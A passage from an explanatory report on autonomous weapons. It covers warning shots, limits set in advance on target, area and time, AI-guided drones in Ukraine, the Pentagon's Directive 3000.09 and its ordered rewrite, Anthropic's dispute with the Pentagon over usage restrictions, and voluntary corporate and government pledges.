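### Do warnings reduce shootings?

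Operators of the Sentry Tech are said to have used it mainly for warning shots. Before it entered full service, an Israeli officer promised that soldiers would be able to distinguish terrorists from civilians and "won't fire needlessly", according to Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* (2008). Two years later, The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* reported that Israeli media put the number of people killed with the system at several dozen. The army refused to give a total, but admitted killing at least two Palestinians several hundred metres inside the fence. The no-man's-land there was unmarked and up to 300 metres deep.

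Those deaths don't disprove the claim, because operators could have fired hundreds of warning shots for each person they killed. Checking it would require counts of both warning shots and deaths. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether the warning shots prevented any deaths.

After a series of tragic incidents in Iraq, the US Army banned warning shots and gave soldiers a sequence of other steps, including lights, signs and loudspeakers. John Spencer, a retired infantry soldier who served there, explains why in *Warning Shots Are a Tactical Risk with Strategic Consequences* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). A bullet fired into the air comes down unpredictably, a ricochet can kill a bystander, and frightened soldiers may lose track of when they are allowed to shoot. Spencer is generally sympathetic to the Israeli army but thinks it should make the same change. The article draws on experience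 and gives no figures for shootings before and after the ban.

A steady mount and a laser rangefinder should make a sentry gun's warning shots more accurate than a nervous soldier's, but the shots would still be risky because the person might run towards the line of fire. If the operator aims 5 metres to one side of somebody 500 metres away and the bullet takes 0.7 seconds to arrive, a person running that way at 5 metres a second would cover 3.5 of those metres before it did. The bullet could also hit someone farther away. In The National's *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza* (2026), a resident of western Gaza City describes bullets hitting the walls of a fifth-floor flat far from the yellow line. Local investigators suspect that a gun on one of the cranes killed a man at a café in the same district. It isn't known whether any of these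 bullets were warning shots.

Warning shots can also fail. An Israeli sniper told Israel Hayom about firing near a woman who was approaching soldiers, then twice more close to her feet. She kept walking, and the sniper shot her. An attacker might have kept walking, but so might someone in shock or despair.

Some soldiers say their units warned only certain people, or nobody. In *Adult, male — kill*, published by the Israeli veterans' group Breaking the Silence, one soldier says the orders in Gaza's perimeter zone in 2024 were to kill adult men and to fire at women and children only to drive them away. Another soldier, in an account of drone strikes relayed by Democracy Now!, said the unit never fired warning shots at people trying to return home. In June 2026, field commanders said they now had orders to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire near the yellow line, but the army denied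 any change (Green Shaulov, 2026, *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*). If these accounts are right, commanders can introduce or withdraw warnings by changing an order, without changing any weapon.

None of these accounts compares shootings with and without warnings. Sentry guns would make such a comparison fairly easy, because their cameras and software could record each warning, how the person responded and whether the operator fired. An army could compare similar stretches of fence with different warnings, such as a voice alone and a voice with a searchlight. It would also have to identify the people it shot, or it could count a deaf farmer as an attacker who ignored the warning.

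## Limits set before the weapon is switched on

An operator approves a shot or issues a warning after the gun has detected somebody. A commander can also protect people before the weapon is switched on, by restricting what it may attack, where and for how long. If the weapon fires by itself and nobody can stop it, these limits are the only safeguards left.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), armies already use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. The ICRC wants a treaty to require limits on targets, area, duration and scale, a position it restates in ICRC (2026).

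### How each limit works and how it fails

| Limit | How people set it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | They load a target profile, such as the signal of one radar model or the shape and heat of a tank | A harmless object matches the profile, a sensor misreads it, or the enemy uses decoys |
| Area | They enter a boundary, which the weapon compares with its own position; a gun can have metal stops that limit how far it turns | The weapon loses track of where it is |
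| Duration | They set a timer that ends the search | Civilians arrive before the time runs out |
| Number of engagements | They cap the number of attacks or load little ammunition | The first attack hits the wrong target, or one blast kills several people |
| Self-deactivation | They program the weapon to disarm, land or destroy itself if the time runs out or a fault occurs | The mechanism fails, or a drone comes down on somebody |
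| No change of mission | They lock the software and settings before launch | An earlier update has changed how the software behaves, or it reacts unexpectedly to a new scene |

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These usually remain lawful targets, whereas a hotel is a lawful target only while troops are using it. They are also easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine. But if soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks, fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

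The enemy will try to defeat the profile. Russian forces have painted trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian recognition software, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Ukraine says the software can tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat. The stripes are meant to make the software miss a real target, which doesn't directly endanger civilians. But if a unit loosened the profile to match striped trucks again, it might also match more civilian trucks.

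A limit on area is much easier to enforce on a gun than on a drone. A metal stop limits how far a gun can turn even if its software fails, but a drone has to work out where it is, often while the enemy jams its satellite signal. Drones can estimate their position from their own movements, but small errors caused by wind or turbulence accumulate, as UNITED24 Media's *Jet-Powered Geran-5 and Shaheds Mark a New Phase of Russia’s Air Terror* explains. If the error grew by 500 metres an hour, a drone could be 3 km outside its area after six hours. Some drones correct their estimate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one that can recognise landmarks such as crossroads. Snow or shelling could make those landmarks harder to match.

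A careful designer would therefore make the drone disarm itself whenever it could no longer reliably determine its position. Treaty law already requires some landmines to deactivate or destroy themselves. A sentry gun that shuts down just stops firing, but a drone also has to come down somewhere.

### A simple model of the risk

The longer a weapon searches and the more ground it covers, the more harmless people and vehicles it will encounter. A simple model is:

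wrongful engagements per activation = protected objects entering each km² per hour × area in km² × hours × chance that one matches the target profile

"Protected objects" here means anyone or anything the law forbids attacking, such as civilian vehicles. Suppose, using invented values, that 0.02 civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre per hour, that a drone searches 25 km² for 6 hours, and that 5% of civilian vehicles match its target profile. On average, three civilian vehicles will enter during the search, and the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.15, or about one for every seven activations. If the commander halves the area and limits the search to one hour, the expected number falls to 0.0125, or one for every 80 activations.

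The smaller search also cuts the drone's chance of meeting a real target to about a twelfth. If the army launched twelve times as many drones to make up for this, it would be back at 0.15. Tighter limits help most when the commander uses them to direct the search to places where civilians are rare or where somebody has just seen a target.

The model counts only vehicles that arrive during the search. If ten civilian trucks were already parked in the area and each had the same 5% chance of matching, they would add 0.5 expected matches, more than three times the original figure. The model also assumes that vehicles arrive at a steady rate and that the weapon's mistakes are unrelated. But a battle may cause a whole village to flee along one road at once, and software that mistakes one tractor for an armoured vehicle will probably mistake the next tractor of the same model.

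The model also leaves out bystanders who die when the weapon hits a lawful target, and it assumes that all the other limits hold. It can overstate the danger from a drone that explodes on its target, because such a drone can attack only once. If it attacks a lawful target early, it can't attack civilians who arrive later.

### A fixed gun compared with Harpy

A loitering munition is a drone that circles while it searches for a target, then dives and explodes. One example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes to hunt radars. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous", and the company's website says an army can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. INSS's *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* says its type of seeker needs no human involvement.

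Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also attacks air defence sites. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and has a range of about 55 miles (90 km). Harpy can search for two and a half hours and fly more than 300 miles (480 km). A radar that nobody knew about at launch could start transmitting an hour later and become Harpy's target. Brookings likens such weapons to airborne mines.

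A sentry gun covers a small area but may stay on for far longer than the drone in the example. A gun that fires to 800 metres across a half-circle covers about 1 km². Over a 30-day month, it accumulates 720 square kilometre-hours of exposure, almost five times as much as the drone. If its profile is simply "a person", as Samsung's engineers reportedly made it for the SGR-A1, everyone who enters will match. At 0.02 harmless people per square kilometre per hour, the gun would fire at about 14 of them a month if nobody had to approve the shots.

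Harpy might make far fewer wrongful engagements while searching a much larger area, because people and ordinary vehicles don't transmit radar signals. If one protected object in a thousand gave off a matching signal, a search of 1,000 km² for two and a half hours would produce 0.05 wrongful engagements. These numbers are also invented, but a narrow target profile can clearly matter more than a small area. But a narrow profile doesn't protect people who live next to the radar, and a commander who didn't know where the radar was may not have known about those people either.

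One advantage of the gun is that it can't drift over a neighbouring village. The commander can also fence off the ground, put up signs and learn when farmers pass. These measures reduce the number of people who enter, which offers the best chance of protecting civilians from a gun that can't tell them from combatants.

Newer loitering munitions can attack a wider range of targets. Mini Harpy adds daylight and infrared cameras to the radar seeker, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic attacks on "both stationary and moving targets of all types". When the cameras are in use, civilians' safety depends on how well the software recognises what is in the images. Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions are setting problematic precedents for human control and that states urgently need binding rules.

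### Drones in Ukraine that carry on without a pilot

Jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards drones that can complete an attack after losing their link to the pilot. Short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to the website Trench Art. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said it would have been impossible without the software.

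With many of these drones, a person still chooses the target. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone. The operator locks on to a target, and the software then steers towards that moving, high-contrast object in the camera picture. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025.

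The advance limits on such an attack are very tight, because a person has seen the target and the drone flies alone only for the final approach. The ICRC doesn't class a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that somebody has already chosen. There is still some danger if the link is lost, because the operator can't call off the attack. The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine uses, acquires its target from an average of 300–500 metres, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. At 100 km/h, it would take 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside the target. The Molniya's software doesn't identify what it is following, so it could perhaps switch to another vehicle that crossed in front.

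The Hornet's software can also identify a vehicle and attack it without an operator. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer in Ukraine's Azov corps says that units divide up the roads behind Russian lines and send drones to their sections in "hunting mode". The officer says that the unit's policy is for an operator to make the decision to attack. The units also modified the drones to extend their range from 50 km to as much as 250 km. A determined buyer may therefore soon get around a maker's limit on range, and so on the area a drone can search.

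Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in about three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The article doesn't report how often an operator confirmed the target.

Russia's V2U drone uses onboard software to search for and select targets. CSIS reports that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communicating with an operator. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS attributes this to the drones' software. If so, the drones either had no safeguard against changing their mission or had one that failed.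 But an operator might have redirected them, because the incident happened before the earliest of those recoveries, when V2Us may still have had modems.

The evidence is stronger for a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Russian operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna on the drones. The Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so they could read its code, which listed the kinds of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. However, the photographs showed two other drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage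 of the one that killed the three civilians. The account depends heavily on officials from one side of the war, but the missing antennas and the code are hard to explain if a pilot was in control.

This drone had limits on area and target type. They didn't protect civilians, because the people who set them had apparently chosen a civilian petrol station as the target. Limits set in advance can guard against a commander's mistakes, but not against deliberate attacks on civilians.

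Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that selects and attacks its own target counts as autonomous even if it doesn't plan its own route. Some experts would still hesitate to call drones of this kind fully autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, in which a drone also plans its route, though the V2U comes closest.

### Why good test results may not carry over

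To set sensible limits, a commander needs to know how often the weapon mistakes harmless objects for targets. Testers can estimate this by showing it civilian vehicles and counting the matches. If it ignores 60 in a row, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. They would need about 3,000 vehicles without a match to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

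That arithmetic works only if the test vehicles resemble those in the area where the weapon is used. Suppose the 5% in the model came from summer tests, but snow on vehicle roofs raised the true figure to 20%. Expected wrongful engagements would rise from 0.15 to 0.6 per activation, even with the same limits in place. Virtual training could create a similar mismatch. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality, where walls and propane tanks may look tidier than they do in a city at war.

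The ICRC argues that war makes the weapons less reliable because the enemy hacks them, feeds them false signals and uses other countermeasures that are less common in peacetime. Tests can include only the countermeasures that testers know about. The Azov officer told TWZ that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months. At that pace, a year-long test programme would assess the weapon against outdated conditions.

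Armies want to update their software quickly. CSIS describes a Russian system, Mushtra-E, that automatically collects new data and retrains and reinstalls recognition software. Retraining might help a drone recognise freshly painted trucks but also make it worse at ignoring tractors, so test results for the old version don't establish how the new one will behave. At a minimum, testers should run the same set of civilian images through every new version before a unit can use it, and keep some of those images out of the training data.

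*Defining Autonomy* also recommends that armies analyse how AI weapons perform after each mission. This is difficult with a drone that has no communications link and destroys itself, because it leaves little record of what it detected or why it attacked. A second drone could film the strike, as one of Azov's does in a video the officer described to TWZ. Without a record, an army may never learn how often its weapons hit the wrong target in combat, and will have to keep relying on tests done elsewhere.

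### Can advance limits count as human control?

The ICRC's reading of the law gives some support to the idea that limits set before activation can keep a weapon under human control. The ICRC holds that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it, since that is the last moment when a person can make the legal judgements. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is on, would be lawful, which is feasible only if the limits are strict. A commander who sends a weapon after enemy troop carriers, knowing that civilian vehicles in the area could also trigger it, would be making an indiscriminate attack.

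Supporters can also point out that armies already accept artillery, whose crews may never see the people their shells hit. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should have to carry AI in future, because it allows a check before impact that an ordinary shell can't make. But an artillery crew chooses a particular place and moment, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas a drone that searches for six hours is, by the end, relying on information about the area that is six hours old.

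The main objection to relying on advance limits is that nobody judges the actual target. The ICRC accepts that users "do not choose, and likely will not know" who or what will trigger a strike. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* says that human input at earlier stages can't replace control while the weapon is in use. In addition to advance limits, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* asks for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

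The seriousness of the objection depends on the target. A commander who has decided to destroy a type of enemy radar would probably learn little from looking at each one, except who is standing nearby. Looking matters much more when the target is a person, who may be a civilian or a soldier who has been wounded or has surrendered. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It said in 2025 that such a ban would match present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects. That claim is harder to make now, because CSIS reports that the V2U's software can recognise human activity as well as vehicles.

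Velez-Green proposes confining such guns to places that civilians cannot enter, such as the DMZ, which would keep most farmers and refugees away from them. But a defector might still walk south with both hands up, and limits on where and when the gun operates cannot make it spare that person.

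## Policies and pledges: who can withdraw a voluntary safeguard

An approve button, a spoken warning or a limit on the search area protects people only as long as somebody chooses to keep it. For American weapons, that choice depends on a Pentagon directive, on the terms suppliers attach to their products and, much more loosely, on non-binding government declarations. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the directive, punished a supplier over its terms and did not join the newest declaration.

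### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not generally require a human in the loop. Reviewers consider how people would exercise judgment in planning an attack as well as in carrying it out, so a commander who chose the area and the hours might satisfy the directive even if nobody approved the shot. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft experiment on automation bias, directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the revision came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system"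 (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive does require a good deal of testing. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. These rules address some of the problems with drifting drones and retrained software, but the directive itself sets no maximum error rate. It leaves minimum reliability standards to one of the department's under secretaries.

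Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must also approve any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, once before formal development and again before fielding. The table shows how the exemptions apply to a gun guarding a staffed base.

| What the gun can do | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Fire only at targets an operator has selected, with no automatic mode | No |
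| Fire by itself at attacking drones while an operator can stop it | No |
| Fire by itself at attacking drones with nobody able to stop it | Yes |
| Fire by itself at people, even if an operator can stop it | Yes |
| Switch between operator approval and automatic fire at people | Yes |

If the US Army wanted the Super aEgis II with all three of its modes, it would need a senior review. It would not need one for a Bullfrog that fired automatically at drones under supervision, because supervised weapons are exempt if they target only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. This distinction is sensible because a drone leaves much less time for a decision than a person on foot does. Guns exempt from the senior review must still pass the ordinary tests and a legal review.

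The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. A deputy secretary also approved the 2023 directive, so the same office could presumably approve a weaker one. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons have gone through the review, or how many have received a waiver.

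The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI", which a 2021 memo turned into six tenets. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts. The director of the review, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the tenets are only "a memo". The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small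 sample, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common such gaps are.

### The rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, warns that the update could radically change the American approach. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, so it doesn't simply tell the Pentagon to discard its safeguards.

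Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might respond by closing their bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who knew this would have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough to study such risks, and asked what the department was doing to protect civilians in host countries.

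The rewrite was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and no replacement seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The changes to watch for would be fairly small changes in wording. For example, if the drafters deleted "materiel" from the exemption for defending bases, a supervised gun could fire by itself at people attacking a base without any senior review.

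The Pentagon may also have changed its policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, but it also discusses future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. It states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and includes new material on limiting civilian harm.

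Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may accurately describe current practice, but it goes further than anything in Directive 3000.09, and a statement to a journalist is even easier to withdraw than a directive.

Congress could make withdrawal harder by writing the directive into law. A Senate committee has already approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

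### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

While the directive's status remained unresolved, Hegseth sped up the ordinary approvals that weapons still need when exempt from senior review. A memo of 28 September 2026 covers equipment for stopping drones, from radio jammers to guns. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's announcement, lawyers should generally finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official hasn't decided on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify the secretary's office.

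Officials must also weigh the danger of waiting. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a counter-drone task force. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, describes each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" that officials must record. The September version sent completed legal reviews to the department's chief lawyers through a deputy general counsel, but the corrected version sends them through the task force's own legal adviser.

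There is a good case for much of this. Drones have been flying over American bases, waiting months for an approval can get people killed, and repeating the same jammer test for each of four services doesn't make anyone safer. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use the equipment, and it expressly does not authorise them to break the law or compromise safety.

Refusals require the extra paperwork, which gives a hesitant official a reason to approve. How much the safety review covers also depends on what counts as a material change. If a maker retrains a gun's recognition software every month and nobody treats retraining as material, the review will have covered only one of that year's twelve versions. The 2023 directive separately requires testing after software changes, but the Pentagon is rewriting the text that contains this requirement.

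The pressure for speed is likely to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to the command, according to a planning memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officers whose success depends on fielding drones quickly will probably find it harder to defend a slow review.

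### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A supplier can also prohibit certain uses of its product. The AI company Anthropic tried this with its language model, Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Nobody has reported that any of the sentry guns described above runs on Claude.

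In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

The word "lawful" allows a wide range of uses here. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so a use of Claude could violate the directive and still be lawful. A supplier that accepted the clause would be relying on safeguards that the Pentagon could change on its own.

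Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that military decisions belong to the military and said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making". His objection to autonomous weapons was about present technology, so Anthropic might drop it if Claude improved.

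The Pentagon held that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Its reasoning was that commanders can't rely on a tool if its maker might object to their plans, and that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them.

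Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or declare its technology essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had traditionally associated with foreign adversaries.

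The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August, when she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

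The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. It said the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa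 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

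The two courts also emphasised different kinds of safeguard. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about what a company can train a model to refuse before delivering it. Similarly, a gun maker can sell a gun with an automatic mode and a contract that forbids using that mode, or it can leave the mode out. A contract is easier to break unnoticed, so leaving the mode out protects people better.

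NSPM-11 weakens suppliers' ability to keep either kind of safeguard. It requires contract clauses ensuring that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable it or materially modify it. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. If these terms applied to a gun like the Bullfrog, its maker probably could not keep the power to block automatic fire after delivery. The maker might still be able to sell a gun built without that mode, if the Pentagon was willing to buy it.

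### Pledges by Google and the robot makers

Other companies have made promises to the public, and nobody can easily sue them for changing their minds. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI and saying that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer ruled out any category of weapon.

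In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics in the United States and Unitree in China, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to look into customers' intentions where possible. The pledge did not cover weapons that governments already used, and it could not stop buyers from fitting weapons themselves. Footage of a 2024 military exercise in Cambodia showed Chinese soldiers with a rifle-carrying robot dog that several observers identified as a Unitree model. Even if they were right, Unitree may not have broken the pledge, since somebody else may have fitted the rifle. Ghost Robotics, an American rival that did not sign, had already displayed a robot dog with a gun in 2021.

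### Declarations that governments sign

Governments have made similar promises to each other. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and almost 60 states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration resembles Directive 3000.09 in calling for legal reviews, testing, senior oversight of the most consequential systems, training against automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and does not require a human in the loop.

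A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced further documents, also without legal force.

| Summit | Document | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China; Israel attended but did not sign |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
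| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles for military AI | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but neither the United States nor China |

The drop to 35 doesn't reliably measure declining interest, because the documents differ and a general call to action is easier to sign than a list of principles. But the two countries with the most advanced military AI did not sign the latest document. Even the states that did sign would mostly face only embarrassment if they ignored the principles.

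### Does competition wear down restraint?

At the 2026 summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that everyone keep the safeguards, but fears being slower than a rival that drops them. The Pentagon's April doctrine and Google's explanation both cite this kind of competition.

Competition between suppliers seems to weaken restraint fairly reliably, because the buyer needs only one willing seller. Suppose five companies could supply a system and each had an 80% chance of refusing to provide it without safeguards. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33%. In practice, a company that sees a rival accept the contract may become less willing to refuse. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows how a buyer can use this competition in negotiations. A company can still delay the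 buyer by refusing if its product is much better than the alternatives, and Hegseth credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities".

Whether keeping operator approval puts an army at a disadvantage depends more on the weapon. In Ukraine, an army that insisted on it could lose people and equipment because of its enemy's jamming and faster drones. But if a rival adds an automatic mode to its border guns, people don't approach the fence on the other side any faster, so the army there can keep operator approval without falling behind, unless it expects a mass attack.

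There is also evidence that unilateral policies can last. Directive 3000.09 has existed in some form since 2012, under presidents of both parties. But it may have lasted partly because it bans no weapon and so restricts the armed forces relatively little. A policy that forbade automatic fire at people would be a harder test of whether unilateral policies last.

### Do armies keep safeguards because errors kill their own troops?

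Some people think armies will keep a human in the loop without any treaty, because a gun that shoots the wrong people endangers the soldiers around it. They can point to DoDAAM's customers, who asked for safeguards, and to American commanders, who restricted the Army's Patriot crews after Patriot missiles had killed three British and American airmen. Gallego's letter relies on the same reasoning, since it begins with the risk to American service members.

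The argument works only as far as an army's own losses go. A simple way to see this is to suppose that an army keeps operator approval when:

own troops that automatic fire would save < own troops its extra errors would kill + *w* × civilians its extra errors would kill

Here *w* is the weight the army gives to a civilian's life compared with a soldier's. At *w* = 1 the two count equally, and at *w* = 0 the army ignores civilians. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

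| Situation | Own troops saved | Own troops killed by errors | Civilians killed by errors | The army keeps approval if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun facing people at a busy air base | 2 | 5 | 1 | *w* has any value |
| Gun facing people at a fence beside farmland | 2 | 0 | 20 | *w* is above 0.1 |
| The same fence during repeated mass raids | 10 | 0 | 20 | *w* is above 0.5 |
| Gun facing drones at a base | 10 | 1 | 1 | *w* is above 9 |

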